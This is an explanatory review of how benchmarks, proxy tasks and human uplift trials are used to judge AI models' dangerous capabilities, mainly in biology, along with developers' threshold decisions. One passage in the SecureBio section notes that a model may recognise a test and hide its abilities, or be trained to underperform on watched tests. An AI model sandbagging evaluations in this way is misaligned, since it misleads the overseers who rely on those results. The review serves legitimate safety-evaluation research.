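But strong correlations between skills don't show which skill models will acquire first. If a test becomes harder and every model loses 20 points on it, its correlations with other tests stay exactly the same. Correlations therefore contain no information about difficulty, which determines the order in which skills appear. With people, we know the usual order from experience. Children, for example, can count letters long before they can write sonnets. That knowledge failed for models in 2023, and we can't work out the order for models from correlations among their scores.

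One contributor to *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the human general factor to people all having approximately the same architecture. The contributor doubts that AI systems have such a factor, apart from the raw amount of computation, but calls that exception a huge caveat.

The point about tools also holds. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software problems, so a rating of the bare model is weak evidence of what a determined user could do with it. This is a reason to test models with good tools, but not to doubt that general ability exists.

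The critics also argued that the more tightly models' skills rise together, the more likely several dangerous skills are to arrive at about the same time. That should worry both sides, because a minor incident would then be less likely to give warning before a major danger.

### What an exam takes for granted

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. An exam tests only a few of the skills a profession needs, and examiners assume that candidates learned the rest in training.

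Narayanan and Kapoor add that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and underemphasise practical skills, which are much harder to measure with a standard computer test. A percentile among human candidates will therefore overstate a model's ability even if the model has never seen the questions. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of old ones can get by with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs.

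GPT-4's bar exam results give some support to this view. In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, the researcher Martinez points out that GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays compared with practising lawyers. The essays are the part of the exam closest to what lawyers do every day.

Exams also don't test for faults that human candidates rarely have. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) mentions three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming punished for citing cases that an AI system had made up. No bar examiner checks whether candidates invent precedents, because a candidate who knows the law well enough to pass has no reason to invent them. An evaluator who gives a model a virology exam should ask which faults the model might have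 that the exam doesn't test for.

Much better models have replaced GPT-4, but the argument about sampling doesn't depend on GPT-4's weakness at essays. It gives a reason to expect exam scores to overstate a model's practical skill, but no way to estimate by how much. A later model may well have acquired the skills that the exam leaves out.

### One score, two abilities

Researchers can check this worry by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to ability in the same way for people and models. Sühr and colleagues compare a test without this property to a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

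Suppose that the ability to diagnose failed experiments runs from 0 to 10, and that a written test relates to it in these two ways:

people: score = 20 + 8 × ability

models: score = 50 + 4 × ability

Models start with higher scores than people because they have read so much that they can answer many questions without diagnosing anything. Their scores also rise more slowly with ability, because fewer of the questions depend on that ability.

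| Score | Ability of a person | Ability of a model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 8.75 | 10 |

An evaluator who interprets a model's score as if it were a person's will overestimate the model at a score of 60, judge it correctly at 80 and underestimate it at 90. Subtracting a fixed number of points to account for the models' wide reading would not correct this. A ten-point rise also means twice as much improvement in a model as in a person, so an evaluator using the human formula would underestimate how fast models were improving.

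Sühr and colleagues doubt that a test measures the same thing even from one model to another. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a ten-point gain in law raises the average over all questions nearly six times as much as a ten-point gain in chemistry. A developer could raise its model's average with extra legal training, but it would be wrong to say that this had made the model more intelligent. An evaluator worried about chemical weapons would learn nothing from the higher average.

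People who make this case accept that benchmarks can rank models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why rankings are more reliable than the distances between scores. A score is linked to whatever the test measures, which is linked in turn to the ability we care about. Even if these links are loose, they will usually preserve the order. A footballer who runs 10% faster than another is probably better, other things being equal, but not 10% better.

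The Epoch Capabilities Index has this difficulty too. Its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. That equality comes from the curve's formula, and other curves could fit the scores just as well. According to the essay, the choice of curve would hardly alter the broad picture of progress. But someone who has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know how far apart models are in capability as well as how they rank.

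### Which questions people and models find hard

If a test is invariant, the questions that people find hard should also be hard for models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked this on four exams with difficulty ratings from real students. More than 300 medical students had answered each of the medical licensing questions. The researchers gave the same questions to 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and calculated the rank correlation between the questions' difficulty for students and their difficulty for the models as a group.

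| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation | Questions that at least 19 models solved | The same, among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

The correlations are very low, but they exaggerate the disagreement. For three quarters of the medical questions, almost every model answered correctly, so the results can't show whether each question was slightly or very easy for them. The SAT ratings had only three levels, which also limits how closely the difficulty rankings could match.

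The last two columns are harder to explain away. In medicine, nearly all the models solved 70% of the questions that gave students the most trouble, barely below the figure for the whole exam. In SAT mathematics the gap was much larger (32% against 55%), perhaps because a hard mathematics problem takes more steps for people and models alike, while an obscure medical fact is hard only for someone who hasn't read it or can't remember it.

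Models rarely failed questions that students found easy. Among the easiest third for students, the share that most models got wrong was between zero and 1.3% on every exam. So on written exams, judging difficulty by human standards mainly leads us to underestimate models. An evaluator would probably be wrong to expect obscure knowledge about pathogens to be among the last things a model acquires just because people take years to learn it.

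The gap need not shrink as models improve. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on Dutch word puzzles and finds that models generally do better on the puzzles that more people solve. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human attempts missed and 47% of those that all three got right. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts missed. The researchers examined these puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

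Sometimes it is clear why models and people find different questions difficult. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,968 Japanese quiz questions by whether the answer had an entry in Wikipedia. Human players got 41.9% right when the answer had its own article and 40.5% when it had no entry at all. GPT-4o fell from 96.6% to 87.3%, and Swallow 70B, a model with extra training in Japanese, fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. The overall levels aren't comparable, because the human players were racing to press a buzzer, often before they had seen the whole question. The models' drop still matters, because having a Wikipedia entry made little difference to the people. Models also did relatively badly when the answer was a number.

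For hazardous skills, this suggests considering how much has been published about a task as well as how hard experts find it. The proxy task and the target capability could look equally hard to a virologist but differ greatly in difficulty for a model if textbooks cover only one of them.

Human disagreement is also a poor guide to which tasks are hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a statistical review of studies in which models mark pupils' short answers, finds that the questions on which human markers disagree are not reliably harder for models to mark.

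Li and colleagues also asked their models to estimate how hard each question would be for students. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulties, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1. The estimates were barely better than chance at predicting which questions the same model would get wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.56. ADeLe, which also relies on a language model to rate what each question demands, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on unfamiliar tasks. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ADeLe's accuracy comes from detailed rubrics and each model's own record rather than from models' general sense of what is difficult.

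### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers have checked invariance most thoroughly with personality questionnaires. One asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. Sühr and colleagues cite a sample of 470 people in which this statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating 100 runs of one model as 100 people is debatable.

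*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews similar failures. In one study, three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not show the five-trait pattern that researchers find in people. Standard consistency checks could still give good results. In another study, models gave more socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on and it became clearer that someone was assessing them. The shift was larger in more capable models, which makes it harder to compare new models with old ones on the same test.

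Researchers also cannot work out one correction and apply it to all models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item questionnaire as particular people, based on demographic descriptions. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings.

All this is weaker evidence about ability than its volume suggests. Unlike the answer to a virology question, the right response to the statement about being inventive depends on who is taking the test, and a model might respond by imitating any of the millions of people whose writing it was trained on. The more useful lesson is that consistent scores show that a test measures something, but evaluators still have to find out what it measures. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism,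 racism and morality. The scores were moderately stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but they did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks. In some cases, the models with better scores behaved worse.

### Differences between models and changes within one

The published correlations compare one model with another, but evaluators often want to know what happens when a developer changes a model. Psychologists have a similar problem, which Borsboom (2009) illustrates in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Coffee might make every person more neurotic even if coffee drinking and neuroticism are negatively correlated across people, perhaps because anxious people avoid coffee.

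Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested how much this matters for mental abilities. They had 101 young adults do nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. This let them calculate how scores on the tasks correlated across people, as psychologists normally do, and also within each person from day to day.

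The general factor was much weaker within individual people over time than between people. The researchers measured how evenly all nine tasks shared one dimension, on a scale with a maximum of 3. Differences between people scored 2.93. One person's scores over time averaged 2.08, and 1.06 once the researchers had removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. They also used the correlations between people to predict whether someone would do better or worse than usual on one task, given that day's results on the other eight. With the trends removed, the predictions for almost every task were no better than assuming the person would perform at their own average.

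Psychologists disagree about what this implies for the general factor. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) describes one such dispute. Borsboom and two colleagues hold that differences in such a factor may cause differences between people's scores, while the factor has no causal role within any one person. Weinberger objects that if the factor causes anything, it must do so within a person.

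Models don't have good and bad days as people do, so the human figures don't carry over, but it is still true that a correlation across models may not hold when a single model changes. Suppose that developers with larger budgets build models that are better at both coding and biology, and that across these models each extra point in coding goes with an extra point in biology. One developer then takes a model that scores 60 on both and trains it further on code until its coding score reaches 80. The pattern across models predicts a biology score of 80 as well, but the extra training gives no reason to expect that score to change from 60.

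When Claude Opus 4.1 could reason at length, its score on the OTIS mathematics test rose by 29 percentage points. On the curve fitted across models, the small rise in its index corresponded to a gain of about 14 points.

It is unclear what should count as an individual among models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built on a few originals. A release may be a new model, a retrained old one or an old one with better tools. If each release improves on everything, the releases will appear to share a strong general factor, just as practice made each person's scores on different tasks rise together.

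The distinction matters most when a developer deliberately changes one skill. Suppose a company removes virology papers from a model's training data. The model's results in mathematics, coding and law would barely change, so a forecast based on other models could overestimate its knowledge of viruses. If someone later trained the model further on those papers, the forecast would again barely change, and it would then be too low.

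## The case for tests matched to the hazard and for trials with people

If a company removed virology papers from a model's training data, a forecast based on general capability would miss the change, but a virology test would probably reveal it. Many evaluators therefore distrust inferences from distantly related skills and want proxy tasks as close to the hazard as safety allows. Others doubt that testing a model on its own is enough, since its danger depends on what people can do with it. Both groups accept that evidence improves as it gets closer to a real attack, but they disagree about how much to conclude from less realistic tests that are easier to run.

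### Four tiers of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument, in which researchers interview experts, study why past attempts at bioweapons failed and work out which obstacles a model might remove. These arguments take few resources to produce and brought many of the first researchers into the field, but they rarely convince sceptics who doubt, for example, that progress in coding carries over to biology.

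Evaluations come next, and SecureBio uses the word for anything that measures a capability on a computer, from a multiple-choice exam to a simulated research project. Trials in real laboratories rank above them and compare people who have a model with people who don't. Actual attacks and near misses are at the top.

Even after an attack, it might be unclear whether a model had made the difference. SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI in this way to be nearly capable already and to get only a little extra help, so investigators would struggle to show that the help was decisive. The investigations of the Aum Shinrikyo cult and of the American anthrax letters took years.

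The case for relying on evaluations is mostly that they are cheaper and faster. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat one every year, but not for every new model. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which come between reasoning about how a drug works and giving it to patients.

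No regulator approves a drug on test-tube results alone, as a critic could point out. But a regulator can keep a drug off the market until its trial ends, while developers release new models whether or not anyone has finished a trial of the old ones. SecureBio concludes that we will have to act on weaker evidence than we would accept for a drug.

SecureBio concedes that evaluations can mislead. Answers can leak, elicitation can be poor, and a model may recognise the test and hide what it can do. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a test that regulators watch while the underlying skill keeps growing. Usefulness can also change suddenly even when scores rise smoothly. Coding agents spread very quickly once they were good enough for real work, and nobody knows what benchmark score would mark the same point in biology.

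### What a failed test rules out

SecureBio considers helping to rule out dangerous capabilities one of the main uses of evaluations, provided that the elicitation is good. A model that can do a dangerous task should be able to do an easier part of it, so failing the easier part is evidence that it can't do the whole task, but passing leaves the rest untested. Ho and Berg interpret biology benchmarks in the same way, taking a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk and calling a high score "highly ambiguous".

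A rule-out can fail even when the test is good. The dangerous task may not require the tested skill, or the attacker could get it from a textbook, a colleague or a second model. Perhaps more often, an attacker working for months gets more out of the model than an evaluator did in a week.

The more harm a mistake could do, the less of this uncertainty we can tolerate. Suppose evaluators initially see a 10% chance that a new model could get a beginner through some dangerous work. Of the models that could, 95% would pass the test and 5% would fail it because of poor elicitation. Of the models that could not, 70% would fail. If the new model fails, the chance that it has this ability drops from 10% to about 0.8%.

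Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model would do a thousand times as much harm as needlessly restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%, and a 0.8% chance is eight times that. A model's failure on the test could justify an unrestricted release only if the test missed no more than about 0.6% of dangerous models. These figures are invented, but they show why SecureBio stresses that a false rule-out does much more harm than a false alarm.

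### How close the proxies are

WMDP (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test of hazardous knowledge whose scores rose closely with general capability, measures dangerous capability only indirectly. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg find that many of them resemble science quiz questions, possibly because the benchmark's makers wanted it for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. A model that failed most of them would lack textbook knowledge that an attacker needs, so the test could once help rule out dangerous capability, but by mid-2025 the best models scored close to the maximum.

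ProtocolQA is closer to practical work, as it tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than either, because its troubleshooting questions require practical knowledge that is not on the internet. Expert virologists who could search the web averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

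The harder test did not rule out the capability for long, though. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 43.8% by June 2025, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the test in 2026. Ho and Berg think that beating the experts on this test lends some credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs, but they remain sceptical about inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test.

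A test can also address the right hazard and still measure it poorly. One of SecureBio's evaluations asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order and then assemble into a virus. Few computer tests come closer to an attacker's real problem, but Anthropic plans to stop using this one because its automatic marking can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. The company increasingly doubts that the scores are "meaningful proxies" for biological success. This is a problem of construct validity, and solving it requires comparing scores with laboratory results rather than making the subject matter more dangerous.

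Tests that closely match the hazard are also hard for outsiders to check. If publishing the questions would help an attacker, the developers must keep them private, and everyone else has to trust the results. SecureBio suggests sharing such tests with independent auditors, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes linking cheap tests to expensive trials with a method from vaccine research. A *correlate of protection* is an easy measurement, such as an antibody level in the blood, that predicts how well a vaccine will protect people. Once trials have established the link, researchers can use the blood test to estimate how well a new version of the vaccine will work without waiting to see who falls ill. Similarly, a *correlate of uplift* would be a benchmark score that predicts how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

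To find one, researchers would run a laboratory trial and keep detailed records of how participants used the models. If one model warned participants about a common cause of contamination and another did not, the researchers would check whether benchmark questions about contamination showed the same difference. They would also check whether the overall difference in benchmark scores matched the overall difference in how much the models helped participants. If both checks succeeded, evaluators could run the questions on every new model before its release, for perhaps a tenth of the cost of another trial.

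The analogy with vaccine trials has a weakness, because uplift trials provide far fewer data points. Each participant in a vaccine trial has their own antibody level and outcome, so a single trial can provide thousands of pairs of figures. In an uplift trial, everyone who uses the same model shares one benchmark score, so a trial of two models provides only two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Detailed records help because researchers can make a separate comparison for each step of the work. But as one commenter on SecureBio's article notes, they would still have to guess whether a better answer would have changed a participant's chance of success.

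A correlate may also stop predicting uplift when the product changes. For example, a score that predicts how much people gain from a chatbot's answers may not predict how much they gain from an agent that plans the whole experiment. Predicting uplift from a correlate is so far only a proposal. According to SecureBio, Active Site's laboratory trial is the only uplift study large enough to base such predictions on.

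### Why some researchers want trials with people

SecureBio also sets out the strongest version of the opposing view in order to answer it. In this version, critics say that benchmarks don't measure the obstacles that stop real attackers, so only trials in real laboratories can show whether AI increases the risk. Two papers give arguments for this view, but neither claims that laboratory trials are the only way to show this.

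In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe an attack as a series of steps. Someone forms the intention, chooses an idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, makes a living sample, grows and tests it, and releases it. They knew of no experiments that linked the information people get from language models to success at the later steps. A model might therefore make information much easier to find, yet an attack could remain very unlikely because laboratories, materials and practical skill would still be hard to get.

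The argument is sound but incomplete, because it can hide a large change in relative risk. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers get through the planning on their own, and 1% of those manage the physical work, so that 0.1% succeed overall. A model then raises the first figure to 50%. If the second figure stays at 1%, the overall success rate rises to 0.5%, which is still low but five times as high as before. But if none of the extra people who get through the planning have the laboratory skill to do the physical work, the overall rate stays at 0.1%. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to follow the same people through the whole process rather than test each stage on different people.

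Peppin and colleagues also insist on comparing the model with the internet. One early study, in which students used chatbots to plan an attack, concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no group that used only the internet. Later studies that included such a group found no clear gain from using a model. Those results came from models of GPT-4's generation and are now out of date, but the objection to the missing comparison still holds. Peppin and colleagues ask for realistic tests with proper controls, and do not claim that only trials with people count as evidence.

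Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make the case for trials in more detail. They call benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful help from a model) "essential", but argue that neither measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. They recommend at least three conditions in every trial:

- People work without AI but with the internet and other ordinary resources.
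- The model works alone.
- People work with the model.

The second condition shows where a gain comes from. Suppose people alone score 20 and people with the model score 70. If the model alone also scores 70, the participants may simply have passed on its answers, and a test without people would have given the right result. If the model alone scores 40, the two do better together than either does alone, and a test without people would have underestimated the danger. If the model alone scores 90, people are not using much of what it can do, and a test without people would have overestimated the danger.

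Their main measure of uplift is a ratio:

U = score of people with the model / score of people without it

In the example U is 70 / 20, or 3.5. The ratio is easy to understand and lets researchers compare trials that use different scales, but it can mislead, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial the warning could easily be false. If one of ten people with the model succeeds and none of ten without it does, the ratio is infinite, even though a success unrelated to the model would have occurred in the model group half the time.

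They also want safety trials to guard mainly against missing a real danger. A trial should have enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that matters for safety (fivefold, in their example). When a trial finds no significant effect, researchers should test whether they can rule out a dangerous one, because a trial can miss an effect that exists. Published trials fall far short of this standard. Of the nine that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four don't report the number of participants, and data are available for only one.

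Trials with people can also mislead. SecureBio warns that with the wrong participants, task or duration, a study may seem to show no risk when its design could not have detected one. Ho and Berg add that a trial can overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It can underestimate uplift if it is much shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less determined than an attacker.

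Results also go out of date, especially findings of no effect, which may not hold for the next model. If a trial finds that a model helps people do something dangerous, that model's more capable successors probably do too.

### Is a quarter of the variance enough?

Trials with people also rely on proxies, because participants must work on harmless tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose checking whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a dangerous one. Researchers would rate every task on features such as complexity, the expertise and tools it needs, and how much chemistry or biology it involves, then calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would test how well a proxy predicts uplift on similar harmless tasks. If it explained more than 25% of the variance in held-out results, they could begin to extend the findings to less similar tasks, including the dangerous one.

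The procedure is still a sketch. In a worked example with invented coefficients, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to its target has an 88% chance of being valid, while a proxy with no similarity would have a 68% chance. The example also uses a lower standard of validity. In the appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only 6% of the variance.

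Either bar may be reasonable in behavioural research, where predictions are usually weak. The table shows what each would mean for a decision about a model. It gives the chance that a model with an average score on the proxy task is dangerous, assuming that the target capability follows a bell curve across models and that only the top 5% are dangerous.

| Correlation between proxy and target | Variance explained | Chance that an average scorer is dangerous |
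|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.008% |

A proxy that just meets the 25% bar reduces the chance from 5% to 2.9%, which hardly rules out the capability. To bring the chance below the 0.1% of the earlier example, the proxy would need a correlation of about 0.85, which means explaining about 72% of the variance. Even then, the researchers would have measured the correlation on harmless tasks, and the dangerous task may be less closely related to the proxy.

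Vaccaro and colleagues don't intend to clear models on a single proxy. They suggest fitting a regression, a formula that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the amount the predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one unit. The benchmarks would differ by hazard. Biology exams would help predict biological uplift, and coding and hacking tests would help predict uplift for computer attacks. Developers would use the formula for minor updates and run trials with people as spot checks, or whenever the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

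This makes the low bar easier to defend, but the formula would also determine which models skip the trial. If it predicted too little uplift for a dangerous model, a trial might never take place to correct the mistake. Nobody has fitted the formula yet, and the published trials have too little data to fit it reliably. For any one task in Vaccaro and colleagues' list, there are results for at most three models, and a formula with three benchmarks can fit three results exactly even if the benchmarks are irrelevant. A proxy that explains a quarter of the variance deserves more work, but it explains too little to show that a model is safe.

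### How developers decide

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology evaluations of eight developers in June 2025. Anthropic described ten for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had run any biology evaluations.

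Developers rarely explained what result would have worried them. None of the evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta came with a clear threshold. Anthropic did give thresholds, but they were hard to interpret. In a trial where people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could go that high.

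Claude Opus 4 produced a gain of about 2.5 times in that trial, half the threshold, but Anthropic still took its precautionary step. It concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", where ASL-3 is its name for the stricter level of safeguards. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the tests that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. Both judgements are reasonable if a false rule-out would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards.

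In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reasons in the same way about known weapons. A model crosses the company's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use these weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the company's benchmark of 0.80, and scored well above the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic infers from these and other results only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold", and it applies the safeguards as if it had.

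In computer security, OpenAI has moved beyond such precautionary conclusions. It rates a model as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. In an announcement about a possible shift in capabilities beyond those of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI inferred from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

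Google DeepMind uses tests partly as early warnings, combining what it calls "early-warning evaluations" with a broader assessment of each model (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger further assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for computer security but not the critical level, according to a summary of its model card by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published documents. Under this approach, a developer can respond to a passed proxy task with precautions and further assessment without treating it as proof of danger.

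The hardest decisions concern new biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Three months later, the automated tests could not have ruled out that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2. In one of them, models study data on RNA sequences and design better ones. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field and concluded that it matches the best of them. Anthropic regards such tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision and also relies on experts, who reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and misjudged technical details. Anthropic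 infers that these faults "limit the model's effectiveness at serving as a substitute" for scarce experts, and concludes that the model does not cross CB-2.

The inference is plausible because the faults bear directly on what a specialist contributes. But it depends on the judgements of a few people, who did not all agree. Two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third scored it zero. In a separate exercise on crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists working with the model from those of specialist teams. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely closed the gap in that scenario. The red teamers had also mostly used an earlier version of the model without safety training. Some of the weaknesses may have been worse in that version, so the tests may have underestimated the released model. Anthropic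 says this modestly reduces its confidence.

Later decisions build on that one. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did not cross CB-2 either, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Each comparison may be correct, but a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this worry about the next model, released in November. Anthropic again reported better results and again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, and doubts that the method will show in advance when a model has overcome the weaknesses that the decision depends on.

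## Do models' abilities group together as people's do?

People's scores on mental tests share a general factor, and beneath it the tests group into broad abilities such as reasoning, quantitative knowledge and specialised knowledge. If models' scores had the same structure, an evaluator could choose a proxy task from the same broad ability as the target capability, as they would for a person. Researchers who have looked for this structure in models agree that scores correlate and that the general factor is strong, but they have mostly failed to find the same broad abilities beneath it.

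### Six studies of models' scores

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made an early attempt to find how models' abilities group together, using models of GPT-3's generation. Ilić and Gignac later studied hundreds of models from a public leaderboard. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, provide more recent data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that remain after accounting for general capability, and Krakauer examines whether the general factor has changed over time.

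Some of these researchers used exploratory factor analysis, in which a program searches for the groups of tests that best explain the correlations. Others used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the groups beforehand and check how well those groups fit the data.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory | Three correlated factors, 82% of the variance together |
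| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory | General factor, 66%, plus a factor for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory | One factor, 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Confirmatory | General factor plus one factor for each benchmark |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those in the ECI from 2023 or later | Principal components | First component about half, weak second component |
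| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component 90% |

The percentages depend on the method and on how varied the tests are. Epoch's figure is probably the lowest because its data include computer games, computer-aided design and questions about videos as well as exams. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

The models' scores in Ilić and Gignac's study correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the human figure, partly because tests for models can be very long. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has 10,042 questions, more than anyone could answer without tiring. Random error weakens correlations, and longer tests contain less of it. When the researchers kept only the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests also didn't measure spatial ability, so a closer human comparison is the verbal parts of the Wechsler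 intelligence tests, where people's scores correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Allowing for both differences closes most of the gap, so on written tests models' abilities may be only slightly more closely linked than people's.

Burnell and colleagues found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). These correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. The researchers had only 29 models from which to estimate the 351 correlations among their 27 tests. The three factors also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit for which Ilić and Gignac treat 0.95 as acceptable. A second method, designed for small samples, gave a similar grouping, but it used the same 29 models, nearly all of them long obsolete.

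Haznitrama and colleagues have the best recent evidence for a single factor. Their ten benchmarks include science questions, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions and working through tasks with tools. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, is very unlike an exam, but its loading was still 0.83, which means the general factor accounted for about 70% of the variation in its scores.

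Hardy and colleagues used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures for models' abilities. They preferred the one in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its general ability and a separate ability specific to the question's benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for general ability alone. A structure with six unrelated benchmark abilities also reached 0.95, but it explained the correlations between questions less well.

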